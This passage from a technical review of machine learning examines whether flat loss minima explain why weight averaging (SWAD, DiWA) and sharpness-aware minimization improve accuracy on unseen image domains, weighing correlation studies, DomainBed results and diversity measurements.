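The mean rise and the trace therefore rank networks of equal size the same way, but the worst rise can rank them differently. Suppose network A's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 100, network B's has 1,000 eigenvalues of 1, and all other eigenvalues are zero. B is 100 times as flat as A by the worst rise, but A is ten times as flat as B by the trace. With 23 million weights, a random step has almost no component along A's one steep direction, so 100 random samples would miss it.

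The measures differ even more away from a minimum, because only the worst-case rise in loss depends on the gradient. Weights trained on source domains are rarely at a minimum of the target loss, so a worst-case measurement on the target would mostly reflect the size of the target loss gradient at those weights.

The choice between the measures also depends on the data. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, show this with a linear predictor in which every coefficient is the product of two trained weights. Once each weight's perturbation is suitably scaled, the average sharpness (the opposite of flatness) is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case sharpness is the largest absolute value. A predictor with coefficients $(3,0,0,0)$ is therefore flatter on average than one with $(1,1,1,1)$,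 because the sums are 3 and 4, but sharper in the worst case, because the largest values are 3 and 1.

A small sum is the better sign of a good predictor when only a few inputs matter in the true relation, and a small maximum is better when many matter about equally. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 such predictors on a problem where only a few inputs matter. The right average measure had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but the average and worst-case measures could rank the predictors in opposite orders. They conclude that no measure of sharpness works for all data.

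### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues objected that a network can be made sharper or flatter without changing any of its predictions. A two-layer network with one hidden unit shows how. Let

$$f(x)=a\max(0,wx),$$

where the maximum is the ReLU function used in most image networks. Multiplying $w$ by a positive number $c$ and dividing $a$ by $c$ leaves $f$ exactly as it was. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, in which every hidden unit can have its own factor $c$, so a layer of 1,000 units allows 1,000 independent rescalings.

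Suppose the only training example is $x=1$ with label 1, and the loss is $(aw-1)^2$. Both $a=w=1$ and $a=0.1$, $w=10$ fit the example perfectly and give the same output for every $x$.

| Measure | $a=1$, $w=1$ | $a=0.1$, $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200 |
| Worst rise within $\gamma=0.1$ | 0.021 | 1.0 |
| Average adaptive sharpness | $2\rho^2$ | $2\rho^2$ |

The second network is 50 times as sharp as the first, as measured by the trace, yet both would make the same predictions on any test image. Raw flatness therefore cannot by itself determine accuracy on any domain.

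The last row shows the usual remedy, adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size, so $\rho=0.01$ means changes of about 1%. Multiplying a weight by $c$ also multiplies its perturbation by $c$, and the two effects cancel. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that this cancellation holds for the main rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers, including those created by normalization layers.

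The objection is weaker against SWAD's plots than against comparisons of unrelated networks. All the networks in those plots started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make one layer's weights ten times larger and the next layer's ten times smaller. But training methods can still change the size of the weights, and a fixed radius doesn't adjust for that.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the classifier's confidence. Once a classifier labels all its training images correctly, multiplying its logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the cross-entropy without changing its predictions. For a classifier with one weight and two classes, raising the logit for the correct class from 2 to 20 reduces the curvature, measured relative to the size of the weight, from about 0.4 to less than a millionth. Logit normalization removes this effect by dividing each image's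 logits by their standard deviation across classes.

A formula for the last layer shows how closely flatness depends on confidence. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive the exact Hessian trace for a final layer that follows the averaging of features over image positions, as in ResNet-50. For one image with average features $\bar\phi$ and predicted class probabilities $\hat y_j$, it is

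$$\mathrm{tr}(H)=\|\bar\phi\|^2\sum_j\hat y_j(1-\hat y_j).$$

With two classes, the sum is 0.18 if the network gives one class a probability of 0.9, and 0.02 if it gives it 0.99. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so if the features are equally long, a network that confidently labels every sketched dog a horse is just as flat in this layer as one that confidently labels them all dogs. Taleghani and colleagues use a version that also accounts for rescaling, but the curvature in that version doesn't depend on the labels either.

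In transformers, even adaptive sharpness can change when the model's function does not. Attention layers depend on the product of two weight matrices, which stays the same if one is multiplied by any invertible matrix and the other by its inverse. Adaptive sharpness scales perturbations weight by weight, which does not account for all of these changes. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) argues that this is why earlier studies found only weak correlations between sharpness and generalization in transformers, and redefines sharpness to remove the effect.

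### Correlations on ordinary test data

When training and test images come from the same distribution, several studies find that flatter networks do better. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation between validation loss and the average rise in loss under perturbations on three small-image datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For convolutional networks on standard benchmarks, Taleghani and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between their measure and the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance.

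A network can have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy and still be a much worse classifier. For example, a network with 70% accuracy in training and 69% in testing has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 90%. DomainBed compares accuracies, so a measure that predicts only the gap might not identify the better network.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness tracks test error in 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, all with at most 1% training error. They varied the learning rate, data augmentation, use of mixup (training on blends of two images) and strength of SAM, and tried twelve definitions of sharpness. For the ResNets, worst-case adaptive sharpness correlated strongly with test error among networks that shared the same augmentation and mixup settings. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 with logit normalization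 and −0.36 without it. For the transformers, it was −0.68 without normalization, so sharper networks were usually more accurate.

These figures are Kendall rank correlations, which compare every pair of networks. The coefficient is the share of pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. A positive value means flatter networks tend to be more accurate. A value of −0.68 means the sharper network had the lower error in 84% of pairs.

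### Correlations under shift

The same study is the broadest test of flatness on shifted data. It uses four sets of networks:

- 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with test errors between 21.8% and 37.2%;
- similar transformers first pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k;
- 72 CLIP networks, consisting of the original and 71 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet;
- 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with runs that differ only in their random seed.

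The shifted image sets include drawings, sketches and other artistic renditions, deliberately difficult photos, and objects in unusual positions. The shifted text comes from HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple cues, such as shared words, give the wrong answer. The table gives the correlations for worst-case adaptive sharpness without logit normalization and for average adaptive sharpness with it. Each range covers either five shifted image sets or three parts of HANS, at one perturbation radius for each combination of measure and set of networks.

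| Networks | Worst case, ordinary data | Worst case, shifted data | Average, ordinary data | Average, shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet from scratch | −0.42 | −0.45 to −0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | −0.10 | −0.07 to 0.11 | −0.12 | −0.14 to −0.08 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 0.20 | −0.58 to 0.08 | −0.21 | −0.32 to −0.02 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.04 | −0.24 to −0.07 | −0.37 | −0.48 to 0.24 |

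With 50 to 72 networks, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.2 in either direction. The only clear success for flatness is in the top row, where average sharpness with normalized logits predicted accuracy on all five shifted sets. But for the same networks, average sharpness without normalization had correlations between −0.60 and −0.40 at the smallest radius. The result also did not hold for the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that none of these settings supports the claim that flatter networks generalize better.

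The fine-tuned CLIP networks matter most for averaging, because Wortsman and colleagues built their model soups from the same 72 networks. On the difficult photos, worst-case sharpness correlated with error at −0.58, so the sharper network was more accurate in 79% of pairs. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate is the likely cause. A low learning rate leaves a network sharper, but it also changes CLIP's pretrained features less, and those features work well on shifted data. Sharpness would then be a side effect of staying close to the pretrained network. This fits the results for CLIP on DomainBed, where much of the gain from averaging came from avoiding the damage done by fine-tuning.

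The learning rate cannot explain the BERT results, because all 50 runs used the same one. The runs had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their error rates on one part of HANS ranged from 45% to 95%. Despite this wide variation, the correlations for worst-case sharpness were close to what chance would give. Average sharpness had a correlation of −0.48 on one part of HANS and 0.24 on another.

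Even the size of the perturbation can reverse the result. For the CLIP networks on artistic renditions, average sharpness with normalized logits had a correlation of −0.36 at a perturbation radius of 0.001, −0.02 at 0.002 and 0.26 at 0.004.

The controlled networks on CIFAR-10 are closer to SWAD's setting, at least in architecture. For ResNet-18, all the sharpness measures that do not scale perturbations by weight size correlated positively with error on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images, but only weakly (0.04 to 0.24). These measures include the kind of mean rise in loss that Cha and colleagues plotted. For the small vision transformers, the same kinds of measure correlated negatively with error (−0.63 to −0.14). SWAD's finding that flatter ResNets do better agrees in sign with this larger study, but it does not carry over to transformers.

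### What predicts accuracy on DomainBed

Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran the largest test on domain generalization data itself, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 ERM networks on PACS, VLCS and a set of rotated handwritten digits, with 100 random hyperparameter settings for every choice of source domains. Networks with the same accuracy on source validation data often had very different accuracy on the target domain. Andriushchenko and colleagues summarize the study as finding that its measure of sharpness did not correlate well with accuracy outside the training distribution.

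Other quantities did better, including the entropy of the predictions (how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes), the distance between source and target features, and measures based on the Fisher information. The Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the log-probability when labels are drawn from the network's own predictions. In Taleghani and colleagues' analysis, it equals the Hessian in the last layer of a classifier, so its success seems at first to support flatness.

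However, Vedantam and colleagues set aside half of the target images for computing such measures, which gave them information that source flatness doesn't provide. The last-layer formula also suggests that the Fisher information and the entropy both partly measure confidence. If so, the useful information is the network's confidence on the new images, which nobody can measure before seeing the target domain.

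Recent work also gives reasons to doubt that the shape of the source loss is enough to predict accuracy on unseen domains. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) reports continuous paths between networks along which the source loss stays low while accuracy on unseen domains goes from poor to high. The paper also constructs a flat solution at which the gradients of the separate source domains disagree. This adds to the problem raised by *DGSAM*, that a pooled loss can be flat where the losses on single domains are steep.

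### Choosing between averaged networks

The correlation studies measure almost only single networks, so they provide only indirect evidence about averaging. Averaging a set of CLIP networks could produce a flatter and more accurate network even though the flatter members of the set are less accurate, because differences in learning rate between members need not affect how the average compares with them. The negative correlations rule out flatness as a general predictor of accuracy on unseen domains, but they don't settle whether averaging works by flattening.

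In Cha and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, SWAD raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.5% to 77.0% on ordinary photos and from 36.7% to 38.8% on artistic renditions. The flatter CLIP networks usually did worse on artistic renditions. But Cha and colleagues reported only accuracy for this experiment, so it is unknown whether the averaged ResNet was flatter on either kind of image.

A useful flatness measure would let someone with only source data choose between, for example, a SWAD solution and a DiWA solution, but no current measure has been shown to predict which averaged network will do better on a new domain. The closest test compared SWAD with the two versions of SWA on PACS, where the flattest average was also the most accurate. Three averages on one dataset are too few to establish a rule, and across larger sets of networks the relation between flatness and accuracy changes sign with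 the architecture, the normalization and the radius used to measure flatness.

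## Sharpness-aware training as a test of the flatness account

The networks in the correlation studies differed in many ways besides flatness, such as learning rate and data augmentation. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) allows a more direct test. If flatness causes the gains from averaging, SAM should match those gains on unseen domains, and combining the two should work best. On DomainBed, SAM helped less than averaging did, and averages of networks trained with SAM scored lower than averages of networks trained without it. Both results count against the flatness account, but several features of the experiments weaken this evidence.

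### How SAM updates the weights

SAM tries to minimize the robust loss from SWAD's theorem, the worst value of the training loss $L$ within a radius $\rho$ of the weights. Finding the exact worst perturbation at every step would take too long. SAM therefore treats the loss near the current weights $\theta_t$ as a plain slope, on which the worst move is a step of length $\rho$ straight uphill:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta_t)}{\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|}.$$

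It then computes the gradient at this higher point and applies it to the original weights, with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t+\hat\epsilon).$$

Each SAM update takes two forward and two backward passes, twice as many as an ordinary training update. To first order, the gradient at the higher-loss point is the gradient of $L+\rho\|\nabla L\|$, so SAM penalizes steep slopes as well as high loss.

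A one-dimensional bowl, $L=hw^2/2$, shows the effect. For $w>0$ the uphill step leads to $w+\rho$, and the update is $w\to w-\eta h(w+\rho)$. The length of this step never falls below $\eta h\rho$, even at the bottom of the bowl. The weight ends up jumping between two points at a distance of

$$\frac{\eta h\rho}{2-\eta h}$$

on either side of the minimum. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.05$, the distance is 0.0026 if $h=1$ and 0.05 if $h=10$. Sharp valleys therefore shake the weights about much more than flat ones do, which makes SAM more likely to leave them. But SAM doesn't settle at the centre of the valley it stays in, and averaging its successive weights would move them there.

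### SAM against SWAD

Cha and colleagues tested SAM with and without their averaging method, SWAD. The table also includes their own rerun of ERM, the fairer baseline.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, published | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SAM | 85.8 | 79.4 | 69.6 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 64.5 |
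| ERM + SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SAM + SWAD | 87.1 | 78.5 | 69.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 | 65.5 |

SAM gained 1.2 points over the published baseline, and Cha and colleagues took this as support for seeking flat minima. Against the rerun it gained 0.3 points, compared with 2.7 for SWAD. However, SAM's results varied widely between datasets. It beat the rerun on four of the five, by 1.5 points on average, which is a little over half of SWAD's gain on the same four. On VLCS it scored slightly higher than SWAD. On TerraIncognita, the set of wildlife-camera images, SAM scored 4.5 points below ERM, which cancelled most of its gain on the other four.

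The result of combining SAM with SWAD is harder to explain by flatness. The combination scored 1.4 points lower on average than SWAD with ordinary training, although SAM alone did slightly better than ERM. The next table separates SAM's effect on single networks from the further effect of averaging, using the rerun as the baseline.

| Dataset | SAM minus ERM, no averaging | SWAD's gain on ERM | SWAD's gain on SAM | SAM minus ERM, both with SWAD |
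|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +1.6 | +3.9 | +1.3 | −1.0 |
| VLCS | +2.1 | +1.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| OfficeHome | +2.0 | +3.0 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| TerraIncognita | −4.5 | +2.2 | +2.0 | −4.7 |
| DomainNet | +0.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | 0.0 |

On PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, SWAD improved SAM by 2.6 or 2.7 points less than it improved ERM, which more than cancelled SAM's initial lead. On TerraIncognita, SWAD helped both about equally, and SAM with SWAD did badly because SAM alone did badly. TerraIncognita accounts for 4.7 of the 7.0 points by which SAM with SWAD trails ERM with SWAD, summed over the five datasets. Without it, the average gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.6.

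Differences in tuning could account for a gap of 0.6. Cha and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters when they ran SAM alone but used default settings when they combined it with SWAD. According to *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, SAM's performance depends strongly on the radius $\rho$, and later studies needed values outside the range its inventors had considered. The lack of tuning may also be why SWAD appeared to lower SAM's accuracy on VLCS. However, CORAL also ran with default settings when combined with SWAD, and it still gained 2.8 points.

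The PACS experiment with a test set held back from the source domains gives a cleaner comparison of SAM and averaging. SAM helped mainly on the source domains, where it gained 0.8 points over ERM, compared with 1.1 for SWAD. On the unseen domains it gained only 0.2 points, compared with 1.8 for SWAD. SWA with a cyclical learning rate did worse than SAM on the source domains (97.1% against 97.4%) but slightly better on the unseen ones.

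But averaging does not always beat SAM. In the same experiment, an exponential moving average of the weights, which counts recent checkpoints most, scored 85.5% on the unseen domains, the same as SAM. Whether averaging beats SAM therefore depends on which checkpoints are averaged and how much each one counts.

### Comparable flatness, lower accuracy

In the flatness plots for PACS, SWAD's networks were flatter than SAM's, so by those measurements the flatness account predicts what Cha and colleagues found, that SAM was less accurate than SWAD. A stronger test would compare the accuracy of an averaged network with that of an equally flat SAM network.

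Ramé and colleagues ran this test on OfficeHome, with artworks as the target domain. They used the trace of the Hessian to measure flatness for ERM, SAM, the moving average (MA) and a moving average of SAM's weights. SAM was at least about as flat as MA on both source and target images, but it was less accurate on the target. The moving average of SAM's weights was flatter than either, but it was also less accurate than MA.

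The result for SAM alone can still be reconciled with the flatness account. SAM's weights keep jumping from side to side, so they may lie further from the centre of their valley than MA's do, which would raise the worst-case loss but not the trace. However, the variance account can also explain any advantage that comes from centring. Averaging SAM's weights centres them too, which gives a network that is both centred and flatter by trace. If the flatness account were right, that network should have done best.

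The two studies also report different results for SAM. On PACS, SAM's networks had a larger mean rise in loss than SWA's, but on OfficeHome, SAM's trace was comparable to MA's. The two measures should agree close to a minimum, so the difference may come from the datasets and averaging methods, or the radii in the PACS plots may be too large for the quadratic approximation.

Ramé and colleagues also used SAM in the separate runs that DiWA averages, again with artworks as the target.

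| What they tested | ERM runs | SAM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 62.9 ± 1.3 | 63.5 ± 0.5 |
| Average, greedy selection from 20 runs | 66.7 ± 0.1 | 65.4 ± 0.1 |
| Average of all 20 runs | 67.3 ± 0.3 | 66.7 ± 0.2 |
| Average of all 60 runs | 67.7 | 67.4 |

Before averaging, SAM's networks scored slightly higher than the ERM networks, though well within the spread of the ERM results, but they scored lower in every kind of average. The gap was 1.3 points with greedy selection, clearly more than the spread between repetitions. It fell to 0.6 when all 20 runs were averaged and to 0.3 with all 60, though the 60-run averages have no error bars. One target domain and differences of this size are not enough to show that SAM harms averaging in general.

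The table much better supports the more modest claim that the flatness account needs extra assumptions to explain the gains from averaging. Averaging added 3.2 points to networks that SAM had already flattened, nearly three quarters of the 4.4 points it added to ordinary ones. If flatness explains this gain, averaging must have flattened the SAM networks a good deal further, and that extra flatness must have helped far more than SAM's own, which added only 0.6 points. The variance account needs neither assumption, because separate SAM runs still make partly different errors.

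### What lost diversity can explain

Both groups attributed the poor results of combining SAM with weight averaging to a loss of variety among the averaged networks. Cha and colleagues, who had proposed the flatness account, conjectured that SAM's objective restricts how widely the weights range during training and so leaves SWAD less variety to average. Ramé and colleagues later measured the variety between pairs of checkpoints from the same run by dividing the number of errors that only one network made by the number that both made. This ratio was much lower for SAM than for ERM. They speculated that this was related to an earlier observation that SAM drastically reduces the rank of CLIP's representation space, meaning that the network's features vary in fewer independent directions.

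That measurement applies better to SWAD and MA, which both average checkpoints along a single run. It does not directly concern the DiWA averages in the table, whose members come from separate runs. SAM could make the checkpoints of one run more alike without making separate runs more alike.

Lower diversity among SAM's members also doesn't explain why their average got worse. In the four-term formula, apart from the locality term, the gain from averaging is proportional to the diversity (the variance minus the covariance). If SAM's members are more accurate but their average is less accurate, their diversity must be lower, at least for squared error. With many members, the error of the average depends only on the squared bias and the covariance. The following invented numbers show two ways diversity can fall.

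| Members | Squared bias | Variance | Covariance | Diversity | Error of one | Error of a large average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| SAM, smaller deviations | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| SAM, more similar deviations | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

If SAM makes all deviations smaller, the members agree more and the average improves. If it makes the members deviate in the same way, the covariance rises and the average gets worse. An increase in bias would also make the average worse. The measured ratio of errors cannot distinguish these cases, because it also falls when members make fewer separate errors and just as many shared ones. The variance account can explain the lower accuracy of averaged SAM networks only if SAM increases the bias or the covariance on the target domain, and the lower ratio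 does not show that it does.

### SAM in prediction ensembles

In *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this loss of diversity in prediction ensembles. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, and averaged the logits of three networks to form each ensemble. The SAM radius differed between ensembles. The unfamiliar test data were versions of the same photographs corrupted at five levels of severity, with the correct labels unchanged.

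As the radius grew, the networks became flatter, more accurate on corrupted images, and more similar to each other. As diversity fell, the ensemble removed a smaller share of the single-network error. The pattern held for three measures of diversity (prediction variance, disagreement rate relative to error rate, and KL divergence between members) and for both worst-case and average adaptive sharpness. It was stronger in narrower networks and in networks with many weights removed.

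However, the less diverse SAM ensembles were more accurate than the ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues report accuracy for three datasets at five corruption severities, and SAM improved the ensemble in all fifteen comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points. The table gives results for the mildest and most severe corruptions.

| Corrupted images | Ordinary ensemble | SAM ensemble | SharpBalance ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
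| CIFAR-10, mild | 88.90 | 89.44 | 89.75 |
| CIFAR-10, severe | 58.63 | 58.77 | 60.78 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 65.78 | 66.39 | 67.23 |
| CIFAR-100, severe | 34.16 | 34.81 | 36.20 |
| TinyImageNet, mild | 43.62 | 45.20 | 46.48 |
| TinyImageNet, severe | 16.86 | 17.71 | 18.69 |

These results weaken Ramé and colleagues' argument that averaging and SAM fail to combine whenever the inputs shift. Corruption is a covariate shift, and here SAM's benefit to single networks outweighed the loss of diversity.

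Several differences could explain why DiWA's result was the opposite. Lu and colleagues trained from scratch, averaged predictions, and chose SAM's radius by the ensemble's validation performance. They also used only three members, which reduces the effect of diversity on the ensemble's error. Suppose SAM lowers the squared error of one network by 0.010 and the diversity by 0.012. With three members, the lost diversity adds two thirds of 0.012, or 0.008, to the ensemble's error, which still falls by 0.002 overall. With twenty members, it adds 0.0114, and the error rises by 0.0014.

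The theory in the same paper describes a harmless loss of diversity. Lu and colleagues analyse linear models under squared error, with Gaussian inputs and members that differ only in their random starting weights $\theta_0$. They omit the division by the gradient's length from SAM's uphill step. If $A$ holds the training inputs and $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector, the weights after $k$ steps satisfy

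$$\theta_k-\theta^*=\big(I-\eta A^\top A-\eta\rho(A^\top A)^2\big)^k(\theta_0-\theta^*).$$

The term with $\rho$ speeds up convergence to $\theta^*$, provided the steps are small enough. In a direction where $A^\top A$ has the eigenvalue 1, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, each step leaves 85% of the distance instead of 90%. After ten steps, 20% remains with SAM and 35% without it. All members approach the same solution, so faster convergence makes them disagree less.

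But their shared error shrinks too. In this model the squared bias is $\varphi\|\theta^*\|^2/d$ and the variance is $\varphi\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, $\sigma^2$ the variance of each starting weight, and $\varphi$ a common factor that SAM makes smaller. An ensemble of $M$ members then has a squared error of

$$\varphi\left(\frac{\|\theta^*\|^2}{d}+\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\right),$$

which falls in the same proportion as the diversity. The theorem therefore establishes that SAM can reduce diversity, but gives no reason to expect worse ensembles. It also assumes no change of domain, since the training and test inputs come from the same distribution.

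Lu and colleagues propose SharpBalance to recover some of the lost diversity. Each member is trained with SAM only on the images where the other members are sharpest, measured by the squared length of the loss gradient, and trained normally on the rest. These ensembles beat the SAM ensembles by 0.3 to 2.0 points at every corruption severity. The advantage grew with severity on both CIFAR datasets but not on TinyImageNet. Single networks trained this way were also at least as accurate as those trained with SAM, so the ensembles' higher scores cannot all come from diversity.

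The same study retuned Arpit and colleagues' method, ensembles of moving averages, for training from scratch and compared it with SAM ensembles. On corrupted CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three SAM networks with different radii scored 76.3%, and an ensemble of three moving averages scored 75.6%. On corrupted CIFAR-100, the figures were 51.3% and 51.5%. Averaging clearly outperformed SAM on DomainBed but not here, so its advantage may depend on starting from a pretrained network or on the kind of shift.

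### Combining SAM and averaging on ordinary tests

Averaging SAM's weights often works well on test data from the training distribution. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* measured both flatness and performance in two cases, a convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and a graph network that summarizes Python code. It measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, with lower values meaning flatter minima.

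| Task and measure | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | SAM with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, largest eigenvalue | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 80.93 | 82.55 | 82.75 | 83.17 |
| Code summaries, largest eigenvalue | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |
| Code summaries, F1 score | 15.73 | 16.56 | 16.30 | 16.83 |

On CIFAR-100, the four methods rank in the same order on both measures, as the flatness account predicts. The results on code summaries fit the account less well. SWA left the largest eigenvalue almost unchanged but improved the score more than SAM, which lowered the eigenvalue by a third. At least in that case, averaging seems to have helped in some way other than through this kind of flatness.

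The study also compared where SWA and SAM end up. The loss stayed low along a straight line between SWA's solution and that of ordinary training, so both lay in one basin. A line from ordinary training to SAM's solution crossed a barrier of high loss. SAM's solution was therefore in a different basin, but near a steep side, where moving a short way in one direction gave about twice the loss of moving equally far in the other. On CIFAR-100, averaging SAM's successive weights made the loss on the two sides roughly equal. This agrees with the one-dimensional calculation, in which SAM tends to reach flatter valleys but keeps moving off their centre. SAM and averaging therefore have complementary roles.

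The study also compared the methods on 42 tasks and found that they often helped on different ones. On the 12 graph tasks, SWA beat ordinary training in 10, while SAM did so in only 4. On the 10 language tasks, SAM was the best method in 7 and SWA in none. In one task, predicting citations between papers, SAM gained 1.3 points with one type of graph network and lost 0.3 with another, while SWA lost slightly with the first type and gained 1.2 with the second. If both methods worked by lowering the same kind of sharpness, they should help on the same tasks more often.

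The evidence that SAM and averaging combine well is also mixed. The study highlights that the combination beat the worse of the two separate methods in 39 of the 42 tasks, but that is a weak test. By mean scores, the combination beat both methods in fewer than half of the tasks.

None of these tasks involves a new domain in DomainBed's sense, because the study left out domain generalization on the grounds that SWAD's experiments had covered it. Ramé and colleagues still conclude, from comparing its results with their own, that combining SAM with averaging works on familiar data and fails under shift. But the two sets of results also differ in datasets, architectures and tuning, so the shift is only one possible cause of the difference. Testing averaged SAM networks from the same runs on both source and target images would isolate the effect of the shift.

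### Later sharpness-aware optimizers

SAM is only one way to train for flatness, and its particular approximation may be why it fails to match averaging. *Flatness-Aware Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that the worst loss within a radius can be a poor guide if the neighbourhood contains several minima, or if the highest point is not in the direction in which the loss is rising. Its method, FAD, adds a second flatness measure based on gradients in the neighbourhood and uses a coefficient to balance the two.

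*Sharpness-Aware Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2023) gives the flatness account some support. Its method, SAGM, minimizes the ordinary and the perturbed loss together and adds a term that matches their gradients. On DomainBed, SAM, a variant called GSAM, and SAGM all beat ERM, with SAGM scoring highest. In measurements on PACS, SAGM's solutions were also the flattest of the three. Removing the gradient-matching term lowered average accuracy by 1.3 points.

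This is the relation between flatness and accuracy that the account predicts, and it does not depend on averaging, because every method trains a single network. But gradient matching also changes the training in ways other than flattening the loss. Flatness could also improve single networks without being the reason that averaging works. A comparison of averaged SAGM or FAD networks with averaged ERM networks bears more directly on the dispute. If the averages of the flatter networks were more accurate on unseen domains, the poor results of using SAM with SWAD and DiWA would reflect a weakness of SAM or its tuning, and the benefits of flatness and averaging would combine.

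## Do more diverse members bring larger gains?

On the variance account, averaging cancels errors that the members do not share, so members that err on different images should bring a larger gain. On the flatness account, varied members help only if their average is flatter. Experiments support the variance account's prediction fairly clearly for prediction ensembles. The effect is smaller for weight averages. Checkpoints of a single run already give most of the gain, and weights too far apart do not average into a working network.

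### The diversity regressions

Ramé and colleagues trained on three OfficeHome domains and tested on the fourth, art. They formed collections of two to nine networks, either checkpoints taken 50 steps apart in one run or networks from separate runs with the same initial classifier and moderate hyperparameters. On the art images, they measured each collection's accuracy gain (the accuracy of the weight average minus the members' mean accuracy) and its ratio-error (the number of separate errors divided by the number of shared errors, averaged over all pairs of members). If two members each err on 40 of 100 images and share 30 of those errors, their ratio-error is 20/30, or 0.67.

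The gain rose with diversity. With nine members, the slope of the regression line was 0.297 per unit of ratio-error. Accuracy is presumably a fraction between 0 and 1, so an increase of 0.1 in ratio-error corresponded to about three more percentage points of gain. The slope was steeper for larger collections, as the four-term formula implies, because the gain is proportional to $(M-1)/M$, which is 0.50 for two members and 0.89 for nine.

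Diversity in the networks' internal features gave a similar result. To measure it, Ramé and colleagues computed how similar each network's features were for each pair of target images, then how much those similarities differed between two networks. The slope with nine members was 0.179. They found the same pattern when they repeated the main experiments on PACS, with art paintings as the target.

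These regressions are weaker evidence than they appear. For a prediction ensemble under squared error, the gain is mathematically equal to the disagreement among members, whatever causes that disagreement. The plots use accuracy instead of squared error and weight averages instead of prediction ensembles, so the relation could have failed, and they do show that it still roughly holds. The steeper slope for larger collections doesn't favour either account, since moving weights towards the centre of a quadratic bowl lowers the loss by an amount that also scales with $1-1/M$. The regressions also include no measure of flatness, and the more diverse collections may have had flatter averages.

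Changing the diversity on purpose is more informative. Ramé and colleagues did this by mixing runs with different training objectives: ERM, CORAL, and a version of mixup that blends images from different domains. The table gives accuracy on the Art domain of OfficeHome.

| Objective of the runs | One network | MA | DiWA | DiWA, three data splits pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
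| Mixup | 63.1 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| CORAL | 64.4 | 64.4 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| All three | – | – | 68.4 | 69.1 |

The mean of the three separate averages is 67.6, or 68.1 with pooled splits. The mixed average scored 0.8 and 1.0 points higher, respectively, though it should have scored about the same if the variety of objectives had no effect. Its standard deviation is 0.4 points without pooling, so the effect is probably real but not large. Mixing objectives also made the members' features more diverse, as the variance account requires.

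### One run against many

Networks from separate runs are more diverse than checkpoints from one run, even when the runs share hyperparameters and differ only in random details such as batch order. To test whether this extra diversity helps, Ramé and colleagues took 60 checkpoints from one good run and 60 networks from separate runs. They ranked each set by validation accuracy and averaged the best $M$, for $M$ from 1 to 60. On OfficeHome art, the two averages performed equally well at first and both improved as $M$ grew, but the average over separate runs gradually became the better of the two.

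The advantage is much smaller across the whole benchmark. Averaging 20 separate runs (DiWA) instead of averaging within one run (MA) raises accuracy by 0.2 points with a randomly initialized classifier and 0.5 with a linear-probed one. MA doesn't save any training in this comparison, because Ramé and colleagues picked its run from 20 by validation accuracy. The next table shows DiWA's accuracy minus MA's.

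| Dataset | Random classifier start | Linear-probed start |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| VLCS | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| OfficeHome | +0.7 | +0.6 |
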